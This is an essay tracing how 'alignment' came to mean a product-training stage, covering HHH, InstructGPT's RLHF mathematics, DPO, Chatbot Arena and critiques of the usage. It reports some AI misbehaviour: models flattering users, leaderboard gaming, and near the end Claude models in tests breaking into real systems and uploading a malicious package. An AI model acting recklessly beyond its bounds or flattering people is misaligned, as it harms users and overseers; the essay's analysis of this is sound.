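In December 2021 Anthropic, a new AI laboratory several of whose researchers had co-written these OpenAI papers, published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In it, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) call an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless" (HHH). They chose these words because the words were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. They also thought that a very broad definition made measurement easier, since examiners could test the assistant in any way they liked.

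"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) describes a helpful assistant as one that attempts the task concisely, asks for details it needs and ideally redirects an ill-informed request. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, so that it is correct 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. It must also be honest about its own abilities, and not merely imitate a humble expert. A harmless assistant avoids insulting people, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. This definition does not require the user to be pleased. An assistant that meets it should tell a user when their business plan would lose money on every sale.

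Askell and colleagues acknowledge that all three criteria are ambiguous, somewhat subjective and sometimes in conflict. They conclude that whoever deploys an AI must "take responsibility for the way that alignment is defined" and for how far they have achieved it. This can be read as a warning to companies, but it also lets them choose the definition. MIRI had left the meaning of "beneficial" just as open in 2014, but treated working it out as a research problem rather than a decision for whoever sells the product.

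In an appendix on definitions, they describe alignment more abstractly, as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same order. If A wants only for B's desires to be satisfied, A is maximally aligned with B. A can still fail B by being mistaken about what B desires, like Christiano's assistant who buys the wrong fruit. They argue that an assistant which is always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group of people is likely to be highly aligned with that group.

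This argument depends on a stronger kind of helpfulness than the one in the body of the paper. In the appendix, a helpful assistant always tries to do what is in people's "best interests". If someone asks an assistant only to polish the prose of the business plan, it can do that perfectly without mentioning the losses, but it would hardly be acting in the person's best interests.

In the appendix, Askell and colleagues also try to reduce the three criteria to one. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and failing to do something that is in their interest always harms them, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same. Honesty belongs on the list because people value it, either for itself or for its effects. Askell and colleagues accept that an AI aligned with beings who did not value honesty, even on reflection, would presumably not be honest. They keep the criteria separate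 for practical reasons, and suggest a possible fourth, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people meant them. This resembles MIRI's demand that an agent cooperate while its designers repair it.

Bad news about the business plan hurts the user's feelings, which is a harm, so honesty and harmlessness seem to conflict. If both reduce to the user's interests, the conflict is superficial, and the assistant should say whatever serves those interests best. The reduction does not resolve conflicts between people as easily. For example, an assistant that refuses to help someone build a bomb is to that extent not aligned with that person.

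The appendix leaves open whether alignment concerns preferences, idealised preferences, well-being or ethics. It also leaves open whom an AI should be aligned with and how to combine the wishes of different people. Askell and colleagues expect that developers will sometimes have to make choices that implicitly answer these questions.

To measure alignment, the researchers wrote about 200 test comparisons and also asked people to choose between models. Contractors from Mechanical Turk gave the models any text-based tasks they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply, so these paid contractors were both users and raters. The researchers converted about 6,000 choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),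 then hardly changed at 52 billion.

Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the measurement, because the contractors had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, and probably could not see the difference. They trusted their own understanding of the models over the ratings, which was possible only because they did not equate being good with being rated highly.

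### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a much larger effort at OpenAI to train a general assistant on people's preferences. The researchers started from GPT-3, which OpenAI sold through an API that let developers build the model into their own software. GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet. The researchers called this objective "misaligned" because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They named the retrained models InstructGPT.

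OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write and judge answers for InstructGPT. A screening test checked whether applicants flagged the same texts as sensitive and ranked answers in a similar order to the researchers. It also covered how well they answered delicate questions, and for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text. The test therefore favored people who were already inclined to agree with the researchers. In a voluntary survey that 19 of the raters answered, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

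The researchers built three datasets, one for each stage of training:

- **Example answers.** Raters wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The raters had made up most of these prompts too, because customers were not yet sending GPT-3 many plain instructions.
- **Rankings.** For about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, raters ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. These rankings trained the reward model.
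- **Prompts alone.** In the last stage the model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored the results. No person judged these answers.

A ranking contains many comparisons. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. For each pair, the reward model gives both answers a score, r, and training adjusts it to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

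Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The reward model in effect predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other, and the loss is large when it confidently predicts the wrong choice. The method comes from Christiano and colleagues, who compared it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose raters repeatedly compare an answer praising the business plan with one criticising it, and choose the praise three times in four. The best-fitting gap, g, satisfies σ(g) = 3/4, so g = ln 3, or about 1.1. This gives an average loss of 0.56, the lowest possible. A gap of 0, which is equivalent to a coin toss, gives 0.69, and a gap of 2, which is too confident, gives 0.63.

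The praise therefore scores 1.1 higher than the criticism. This difference depends only on how often raters chose the praise, not on their reasons. It would be the same if they had found the praise only slightly nicer, or if the quarter who chose the criticism were the only ones who had checked the figures. In practice, most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so the reward model had to infer proportions like this one from many similar pairs.

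In the last stage, the model learned to give answers that maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it would have done so after learning from the examples alone. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. It is there because a reward model is reliable only for the sort of answers it has seen. When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty in a test that rewarded cheerful text, their model produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily".

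Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If training has made an answer a hundred times more likely, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09. This is small compared with the reward of 1.1 for praising the plan, so a three-to-one majority among raters can lead the model to praise the plan almost every time.

### From user intention to rater preference

The researchers then had to decide how to tell whether the trained models were aligned. They called the definition of alignment historically "vague and confusing" and settled on one in a few sentences. Following Leike's group, they aimed for a model that acts in accordance with the user's intentions. In practice, they used a framework similar to HHH, in which helpfulness means following instructions and working out what the user meant. Because a prompt can leave the user's meaning unclear, they relied on the raters' judgment, and their main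 metric was "labeler preference ratings".

The researchers wanted the model to do what the user intended. They used the "helpful, honest, harmless" (HHH) framework and mainly measured whether a paid rater, rather than the user, preferred the answer. They relied on rater preference only because they had no direct way to find out what the user had meant, and they did not say that alignment consists of being preferred.

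They needed substitutes for the other two criteria as well. Measuring honesty would require comparing what a model writes with what it believes, which nobody could determine. They measured truthfulness instead, by counting made-up statements and using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. They admitted that this captures only a small part of truthfulness. For harm, they had originally asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but raters had to guess too much about how customers would use the answer. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant.

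The researchers broadened user intention to include truthfulness and harmlessness, on the grounds that users implicitly intend both. This is reasonable for most users, but not for someone who wants help deceiving or insulting people. OpenAI's models generally did what such users asked, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

The researchers also acknowledge that the raters did not write the prompts and so could interpret them differently from what the users meant. They told the raters to infer the intention as well as they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The raters could not see where a prompt came from or what would happen to the answer.

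Under the guidelines for the final tests, raters were to judge borderline cases by considering which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. This is close to asking about user satisfaction, except that the rater has to imagine being the user. A rater is less likely than the user to be swayed by praise for the business plan, but also has less reason to check the figures, because somebody else's money is at risk.

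Other parts of the guidelines worked against simply pleasing people. Raters were supposed to prefer an answer that corrected a false assumption in a question to one that was vague about it. For example, if someone asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer had to reject the premise.

The raters' instructions also changed with the stage of the project. When raters were producing training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They explain that training a model to put harmlessness first means teaching it to refuse some requests, which they left to later work because it raises difficult questions. The same request may be dangerous in one product and useful in another, and a model might learn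 to refuse innocent requests.

The reward model was therefore trained on the preferences of people who put helpfulness first, while answers in the final tests were judged by a different standard. This makes the test results somewhat more convincing, because the model was not simply graded by the standard it was trained to meet. It also means that OpenAI knowingly optimised for something other than what it most wanted.

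### What improved and what did not

Raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers put a few well-chosen examples before each of GPT-3's prompts. Raters even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The raters who judged the models had also supplied the training data, which invited the objection that Ziegler's group had raised in 2019. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group of raters who had not contributed training data or taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions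 were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices had been used in training.

These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of 40 people. But the new raters came from the same two companies and, like the original raters, judged responses to other people's prompts. The tests could not show whether the customers who wrote the prompts would have made the same choices.

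Some other results did not depend on overall preference. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41% of the time. Raters judged this too, but by answering a specific question about the text. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. It was not clearly less biased on two tests of social stereotypes, and asking it to be respectful made it more biased by the researchers' measure. Treating the 85% preference rate as a measure of alignment in general would therefore have wrongly suggested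 that bias had improved too.

InstructGPT also made some odd mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits. The researchers attributed this to how few training prompts contained a false premise. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed some possibilities. The researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because the raters had been told to reward humility about what one knows. If so, raters who followed their instructions had taught the model to be vague, much as raters looking for accuracy in 2019 had taught a model to copy.

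The training also made the model worse at standard tests of reading comprehension and at translating French to English. The researchers called this an "alignment tax", a phrase that Askell and colleagues had also used for what might be lost by making a model aligned. They worried that a high tax would tempt people to use models that were more capable but not aligned. To reduce it, they added a third term to the training objective, which rewards the model for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. This removed most of the losses, and the model beat GPT-3 on one test, but it still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and on two tests of reading comprehension.

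The word "tax" treats alignment as something a developer adds to an existing model at a measurable cost. This addition took relatively little compute. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, spending money on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

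### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned their models to the preferences of a particular group of people, not to human values in any broader sense. Paid raters made the choices, following instructions the researchers had written. The researchers also settled doubtful cases, so the models reflected their preferences too and, through them, OpenAI's. The raters disagreed with one another about 27% of the time.

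OpenAI's customers also had an influence, because they supplied most of the prompts for the later stages. They were not typical of the people language models might affect. For most of the project they came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees and so favoured people the staff knew.

Many of these customers were developers who had users of their own. The researchers' term "the user" could mean a developer trying out a prompt or a person using that developer's product, and the two could want different things. The researchers warned that a customer might not care about the well-being of its users, and gave the example of one who wants a model that "maximizes the amount of time a user spends on their platform". A model that served this customer perfectly would follow the customer's intentions while working against the people using the platform. A company that runs its own chat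 service could have the same conflict with its users.

The researchers aimed to show that the technique could align a model to a specific group for a specific purpose. They did not claim that they, their raters or their customers were the right people to consult. They thought it impossible to align one system to everybody's preferences, and suggested that different groups might have their own models, though those models could still affect people outside the group. They cited Gabriel's six targets and said they had chosen inferred user intention "for simplicity".

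### Alignment research reaches a product

Both laboratories had to explain why they were working on chat models when the term "alignment" had come from concern about dangerous machines that did not yet exist. Askell and colleagues thought that anyone who can work on a problem directly needs a good excuse not to. Researchers used to have one, because there were no general, highly capable systems to study, but it no longer applied once there were large language models. Askell and colleagues shared the concern that extremely capable systems would pose a different kind of problem. They still thought it best to align the current ones first, because success would give them something to build on, and persistent failure would be a strong argument for slowing down.

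Ouyang and colleagues wanted a feedback loop in which they could improve the alignment of models that people were using, find out what worked, and keep up with the rest of the field. Several proposals for aligning superhuman systems also relied on RLHF, so practice with it might be useful later. They acknowledged that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Those include problems central to MIRI's definition, such as a machine that pleases its overseers only until it no longer needs to. A feedback loop that relies mainly on raters' preferences is also quickest to correct the faults that raters notice, and less helpful with those they miss.

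OpenAI announced the new models on January 27, 2022, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. The post explains that GPT-3 was trained to predict text, not to safely perform the task the user wants, and continues: "In other words, these models aren't aligned with their users." Nearly the same sentence appears in the abstract of the research paper. The paper also defines alignment and explains how far its main measure falls short, while the post gives no other definition.

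OpenAI told its customers about some of the limits of the work. The post says that the procedure aligns models with the preferences of raters and researchers, that this does not guarantee alignment with any broader group, and that the models are "far from fully aligned or fully safe". It leaves out the three caveats that bear most directly on whether the models were aligned with their users: that a rater may have misunderstood what the user intended, that training put helpfulness first, and that some customers may want to keep people on their platforms. Users had contributed prompts, but all the judgments had come from raters and researchers.

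OpenAI had a good case for calling the work alignment. It described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and by Christiano's account, getting a model to follow instructions it already understands is alignment rather than capability. OpenAI also had evidence that the models had improved in ways other than being preferred, most importantly that they made up less content.

Customers had been able to try test versions of the InstructGPT models for more than a year when OpenAI made them the default on its API. Developers who didn't choose a specific model now got one that OpenAI had trained to give answers that paid raters preferred. OpenAI wrote in the post that this was the first time its alignment research, which it had been pursuing for several years, "has been applied to our product".

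## Alignment as a stage of product development, 2022 to 2026

The training sequence behind InstructGPT soon became the usual way to make a chat model, and the word "alignment" spread with it. Developers came to use the word for a stage of a model's development. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mentions a "post-training alignment process". Meta says in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it made its "aligned" models through several rounds of "post-training, or aligning the model with human feedback". In this usage, a model is aligned once it has gone through the stage, even if it still has flaws, just as a proofread book may still contain misprints.

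A year earlier, Meta's report on Llama 2 described ChatGPT and its rivals as product models that companies had "heavily fine-tuned to align with human preferences", and said this made them safer and easier to use.

### Alignment in textbooks and surveys

In their textbook, Xiao and Zhu define alignment as "the process of aligning model outputs with human expectations". They divide language model development into a pre-training stage and an alignment stage, and they count even writing a good prompt as a kind of alignment that needs no training. One of their examples suggests that alignment in this sense differs from user satisfaction, though the definition sounds similar. If someone asks how to hack into a computer system, Xiao and Zhu want the model to advise against it and outline the consequences. That answer would probably annoy the person who asked, so the "human" whose expectations count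 must be somebody else, perhaps the developer or society at large.

Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), shows how many kinds of work the alignment stage can include. Its stated aim is to meet "human expectations". One chapter covers teaching models to use updated facts, and another covers testing whether they can still follow an instruction as the number of constraints on it grows. Christiano would have considered at least the first a matter of capability, since a model that lacks a recent fact may still be trying to help. The common feature of the projects is that they all come after pre-training.

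Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, give a formal condition. They write P(x, y) for how much people in general prefer answer y to prompt x. Training has brought the model into line with P if

P(x, new model's answer) > P(x, old model's answer)

Gao and colleagues offer this formula as a definition of preference learning. It does not account for why people prefer a response. If most people would rather read praise of a business plan that loses money on every sale, a model that switches from criticism to praise meets the condition. For alignment itself, Gao and colleagues borrow the definition that Kenton's group used, and they treat preference learning as one family of methods for meeting it. Another reason they give for using preference learning is that developers currently need it before releasing a model to the public,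 to keep the model from producing offensive, toxic or misleading text.

The definition of alignment closest to user satisfaction comes from a smaller field, personalised alignment. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as adapting a model to the preferences of different people, groups and contexts "to enhance user satisfaction". The ordinary reward r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x becomes r(x, y, u), where u is the user, and the developer looks for the model that earns the highest average reward from each user separately. Under this definition, a model would be aligned if it praised a business plan for a founder who enjoys flattery and checked the sums in the same plan for a founder who wants them checked.

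One person rarely gives enough feedback to learn from, so developers often pool feedback from people with similar tastes. Xie and colleagues also include systems that use no feedback, such as those that store memories of a user on the assumption that people generally like to be remembered.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues anticipated this development in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). They argued that companies were already personalising their models, but to a few crowdworkers rather than to users. In one project five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. The researchers called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and expected companies to start learning from each user. They saw benefits in this, including a voice for people whom the crowdworkers did not represent, but feared that personalised models would confirm users' biases and make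 them dependent. They proposed a three-tier system in which governments set limits that nobody can alter, companies add their own rules, and users adjust the model within those bounds.

Most definitions in this literature still refer to intentions or wants. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), for instance, describes the core question as whether AI systems behave "according to what humans intend", then lists methods that train on preferences. OpenAI had combined a definition based on intent with training on preferences in much the same way in 2022.

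### Preference training without a reward model

One of those methods, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), made the stage much easier to carry out because it lets developers train a chat model on people's comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Their method, DPO, starts from the goal of ordinary RLHF, which is a high reward r minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the earlier model π₀. For any given reward, mathematicians already knew what the ideal model looks like. It takes the earlier model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation around to express the reward in terms of the model:

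r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

When someone compares two answers to the same prompt, the last term is the same for both and cancels. The rest can go straight into the formula that OpenAI used to train its reward model:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Training now raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the earlier model, and lowers that of the rejected one.

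Raters chose praise for the business plan over criticism three times in four. As with the reward model, the loss is lowest when the quantity inside σ equals ln 3. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds of praise over criticism must then grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If the earlier model was a hundred times more likely to criticise the plan than to praise it, the new one would be about 590 times more likely to praise it. Almost no user would see the criticism that a quarter of the raters preferred. Real training rarely fits the data this exactly, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

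Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as a way to make models "align with human preferences". To test it on summaries and conversation, they had GPT-4 judge which answers were better, after checking that its choices agreed with people's about as often as people agreed with one another. Other developers then replaced human judgments with AI ones in training too. Hugging Face wanted Zephyr, a small chat model it released in October 2023, to be "aligned to user intent" and trained it with DPO on preference data from GPT-4.

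*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) credits the move from instruction following to preference optimisation with substantially improving models' ordinary behaviour. But it objects that developers reduced complicated values to a single score, which made alignment easier to optimise and harder to inspect.

### How common the newer usage is

Nobody seems to have counted, year by year, how often researchers use "alignment" in each of its senses. The evidence that the meaning shifted therefore consists of examples like those above, and a reader who looked could find examples of the older sense from the same years.

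A few partial counts exist. *Alignment*, a 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that rough search results for the word in scholarly writing fell from about 1.2 million for 2015–2019 to 967,000 for 2020–2024. But these totals include unrelated uses, such as the alignment of gene sequences and car wheels. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) began with a November 2023 search for papers on value alignment, which returned 535 results, of which 90 passed screening. The search was too early to capture much of ChatGPT's effect. Dönmez and Falenska combined the years 2022 to 2025, so their counts cannot show a change over time.

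Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and only 9% based values on principles.

Both figures need some caution. Smart and colleagues found their papers by following citations from four earlier works, including the InstructGPT paper and Christiano's 2017 experiments with backflipping robots. All four are about learning from human preferences or closely tied to it, so the papers that cite them are likely to focus on it too. The readers also disagreed fairly often. They gave the same answer about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values at all, which is only modestly better than chance because one answer was much more common than the other. The study is good evidence that people who build on preference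 training seldom define values, but it cannot show that the field as a whole used to do otherwise.

### Ratings by public vote

From 2023, developers also had a public scoreboard for preferences in Chatbot Arena, a website started by researchers at Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The visitor then learns which models wrote the answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) presented the site in their paper *Chatbot Arena* as a way of evaluating "alignment with human preferences".

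The organisers turn votes into ratings with the same mathematics that underlies reward models. They look for the set of ratings, R, that best explains all the votes together, assuming that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model that wins three out of every four votes against another scores about 191 points higher. As with a reward model, the voters' reasons do not affect the score.

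The Arena fixed one weakness of InstructGPT's tests. OpenAI's raters had to guess what a stranger meant by a prompt, whereas the Arena's voters wrote the prompts themselves, so their votes are closer to actual user satisfaction. But they still vote within moments of reading, and many have come to try out models, with prompts such as a made-up business plan, and have nothing at stake in the answer.

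Kirk and colleagues cite the Arena's voting buttons as a typical example of asking people which answer is better without saying in what respect, and warn that people may then take shortcuts such as judging by length. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the Arena's own researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features of an answer to the rating formula: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. They could then estimate how much each feature helped an answer win, regardless of which model wrote it. Length mattered far more than the rest. When they adjusted for all four, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

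Controlling for length penalises useful detail along with padding. A reply that works through the losses in a business plan, for example, takes more words than one that only praises the plan.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the companies instead of the voters. It analysed about two million of the site's contests and reported that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

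Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when no version is better than another. If 27 versions are equally good and chance shifts each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points too high. New votes after release would gradually remove that error, but the company would still have the advantage of knowing which style voters like and being able to release the version that has it.

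Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. To test how much this data helped, they trained a model on varying amounts of it. With the largest share, the model's win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it did no better on a standard test of knowledge. The Arena's organisers disputed parts of the analysis and said their policy on unreleased models was public and open to every developer.

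When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. According to a note, the rating belonged to an experimental version "optimized for conversationality". Developers who downloaded Llama 4 got a different version. The Arena's organisers said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules. They also released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head contests, in which its answers were often long, chatty and full of emoji. When they tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd.

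Manner alone may not explain the difference, since Meta did not publish everything that separated the two versions. But both came from the same model family in the same month, and Meta had tuned the experimental one to be pleasant to talk to. That version was far better aligned with human preferences by the Arena's measure, but Meta evidently didn't think it was the better model to give developers.

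### What "aligned" promises a customer

Four company pages from 2023 to 2026 suggest that advertising is not the most likely place to find "aligned" used to mean "pleasing", though four pages are too few to represent the industry.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model. It listed the benefits as better factual accuracy, more control over the model's manner, and firmer refusals. Later in the same announcement, OpenAI also treated alignment as a continuing risk, saying it had asked experts on "AI alignment risks", among other dangers, to test the model.

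That same month, Anthropic introduced Claude as the product of its research into "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI. The company reported that early customers found Claude less likely to produce harmful text, easier to talk to and easier to steer. The claim that Claude was easier to talk to is the closest any of the four pages comes to advertising user satisfaction.

IBM's explanation of alignment, *What is AI alignment?* (Jonker and Gomstyn, 2024, updated February 2026), is aimed at businesses and ends with an invitation to discover IBM's governance software. Jonker and Gomstyn define alignment as encoding human values and goals into models to make them "as helpful, safe and reliable as possible", and say that it often occurs as "a phase of model fine-tuning". They also cover long-term risk, describing an imaginary superintelligence that turns the Earth into paper clips, and call the threat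 hypothetical.

Jonker and Gomstyn also describe an IBM technique in which a company writes the principles that a reward model enforces. They say this gives developers "almost complete control" over the reward model's preferences and lets organisations change the principles to suit their needs. The customer here is the organisation, and the promise is an assistant that does what the organisation wants, not necessarily one that users enjoy talking to.

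In September 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "our most aligned frontier model yet", and supported this by saying that the model was less prone to sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and encouraging users' delusions. Power-seeking was one of MIRI's worries in 2014. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising people more than the facts warrant, is a way of pleasing them, so at least one company has marketed a model as aligned partly because it flatters users less.

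Advertising can influence more than a consumer's choice of chatbot. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to help people search its archives because Anthropic said its training method produces aligned models, a claim no independent body had evaluated. Their source is earlier work by one of their co-authors, so the Parliament's account would also be useful.

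### Complaints about the word

The best-known complaint about alignment as product work is Jessica Dai's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *The Artificiality of Alignment*. Dai argues that companies under pressure to sell something have let alignment turn into "product development in disguise". Christiano had defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what a person wants, which made the problem look manageable. RLHF then provided a technique "almost exactly tailored to build better products". Dai compares RLHF to the focus groups that companies have long used for product design and marketing.

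Dai doubts that this work prevents disasters for two main reasons. First, choosing values that make a chatbot generally useful is easier than choosing values that would rule out catastrophic harm, and averaging people's opinions is easier than dealing with their disagreements. Second, training on preferences may change only how a model sounds. As a small demonstration, Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Neither model would have used a racial slur, but both invented a stereotypical character, a shy and studious "Mei" who chafed against her parents' expectations.

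Dai argues that the main lines of alignment research suit the companies' products a little too well to be a coincidence. Dai doesn't want the companies to stop, and grants that "helpful, honest, and harmless" is a reasonable aim for a chatbot. The history supports only part of the argument. OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, before there was any chatbot to sell, so commercial interest doesn't explain its origin. It may well explain why companies later spent so much on the method and why other approaches received less.

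Kirk and colleagues argue that the vagueness of the word "alignment" is a problem. They list what researchers had used it to mean, including alignment with standards, wants, motives, preferences, intents, goals or norms of communication, and the prevention of suffering or human extinction. They compare it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term that many groups can unite behind because it has no fixed content. In Laclau's theory such terms serve power, since whoever fills in the meaning can present a particular interest as everyone's. On their account, an AI company fills in the meaning of "alignment" when it writes guidelines for raters, because somebody must decide which behaviour counts as good in a dataset, even if the word stays abstract in a mission statement. Kirk and colleagues do not propose abandoning the word, but they ask developers to state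 whose judgment they are collecting and about what.

A third complaint, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, comes from someone who has worked for years on preventing AI from destroying humanity. It traces the change in meaning to GPT-3. Researchers had introduced "alignment" to describe getting an AI to *want* to do what people want. After GPT-3, they started using it for getting language models to *do* what people want, which a model may do for all kinds of reasons. The essay also separates alignment from "assurance", the ability to tell whether a system is aligned. It argues that companies that call their models aligned mean only that the models seem aligned to them.

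All the confusions the essay lists make the situation look better than it is. Even if every company is sincere, a customer who hears that a model is aligned may think somebody has checked its goals, when the developer may only have completed a stage of training.

The same essay contains the best reply. When the term was new, most AI researchers weren't thinking about the problem, and many doubted that it was real or found it silly to talk about machines having goals. Then came language models that clearly could do a task but didn't do it when asked, and problems that experts had dismissed as nonsense became central to the field "almost overnight". In 2021 and 2022, the laboratories had made a similar case for working on chat models.

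As the term spread, alignment research gained funding and institutional support unlike anything available to researchers who worried about superintelligence in 2014. Smart and colleagues mention a £15 million Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave alignment a special track at its 2026 conference. The call for papers, which Language Log reprints, includes both how to model "a diverse set of human preferences" and how to control systems that surpass human intelligence.

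It is hard to say how much of this was due to the shared word, since impressive models might have attracted the money under any name. The reply also doesn't answer the essay's objection, because a word can attract funding and mislead customers at the same time. But it does count against the idea that the newer usage simply replaced the older one, since the conference put both under one heading.

### The older meaning inside the same companies

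In July 2023, while it was selling GPT-4 as a better-aligned product, OpenAI announced a team to align machines much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had worked on InstructGPT, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, were to lead it. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far and set a four-year deadline. It said existing techniques such as RLHF would not be enough because they depend on human supervision, and people could not reliably supervise an AI far smarter than themselves.

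The team looked for an experiment that could stand in for this future problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had a weak model supervise a strong one, as people might one day have to supervise a superior machine. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, mistakes included, and measured how far it rose above its teacher. Xiao and Zhu, who include the work in their chapter on alignment, give the measure as

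gap recovered = (student's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60, the strong model could reach 90 with correct answers, and the student reaches 84, the student has recovered 24 of 30 points, or 0.8 of the gap. The researchers' best method recovered about that much on a set of ordinary language tasks. They did much worse when the task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer, where simple training on the weak model's choices usually recovered only around a tenth of the gap. Companies had built their alignment stage on these preference judgments, which carried over worst from a weak supervisor.

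OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, when Leike and Sutskever left. Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His criticism supports Dai's view of the incentives. It also shows that senior people at OpenAI still used the older meaning of "alignment" and judged the company by it.

Anthropic applied a similar standard to its own models in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Claude models had broken into real computer systems on four occasions during security tests. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that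 their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

A rater who saw only the assigned task and its result might have given these models high marks, since they had been asked to break into computers and did so. Whether they were aligned under Christiano's definition is less clear, because a model that honestly believed the simulation story was trying to do what its operators wanted. Anthropic based its judgment on how the models treated the signs that the story was false. A helper who cares what you want will stop and check when the evidence suggests you would hate what they are about to do.

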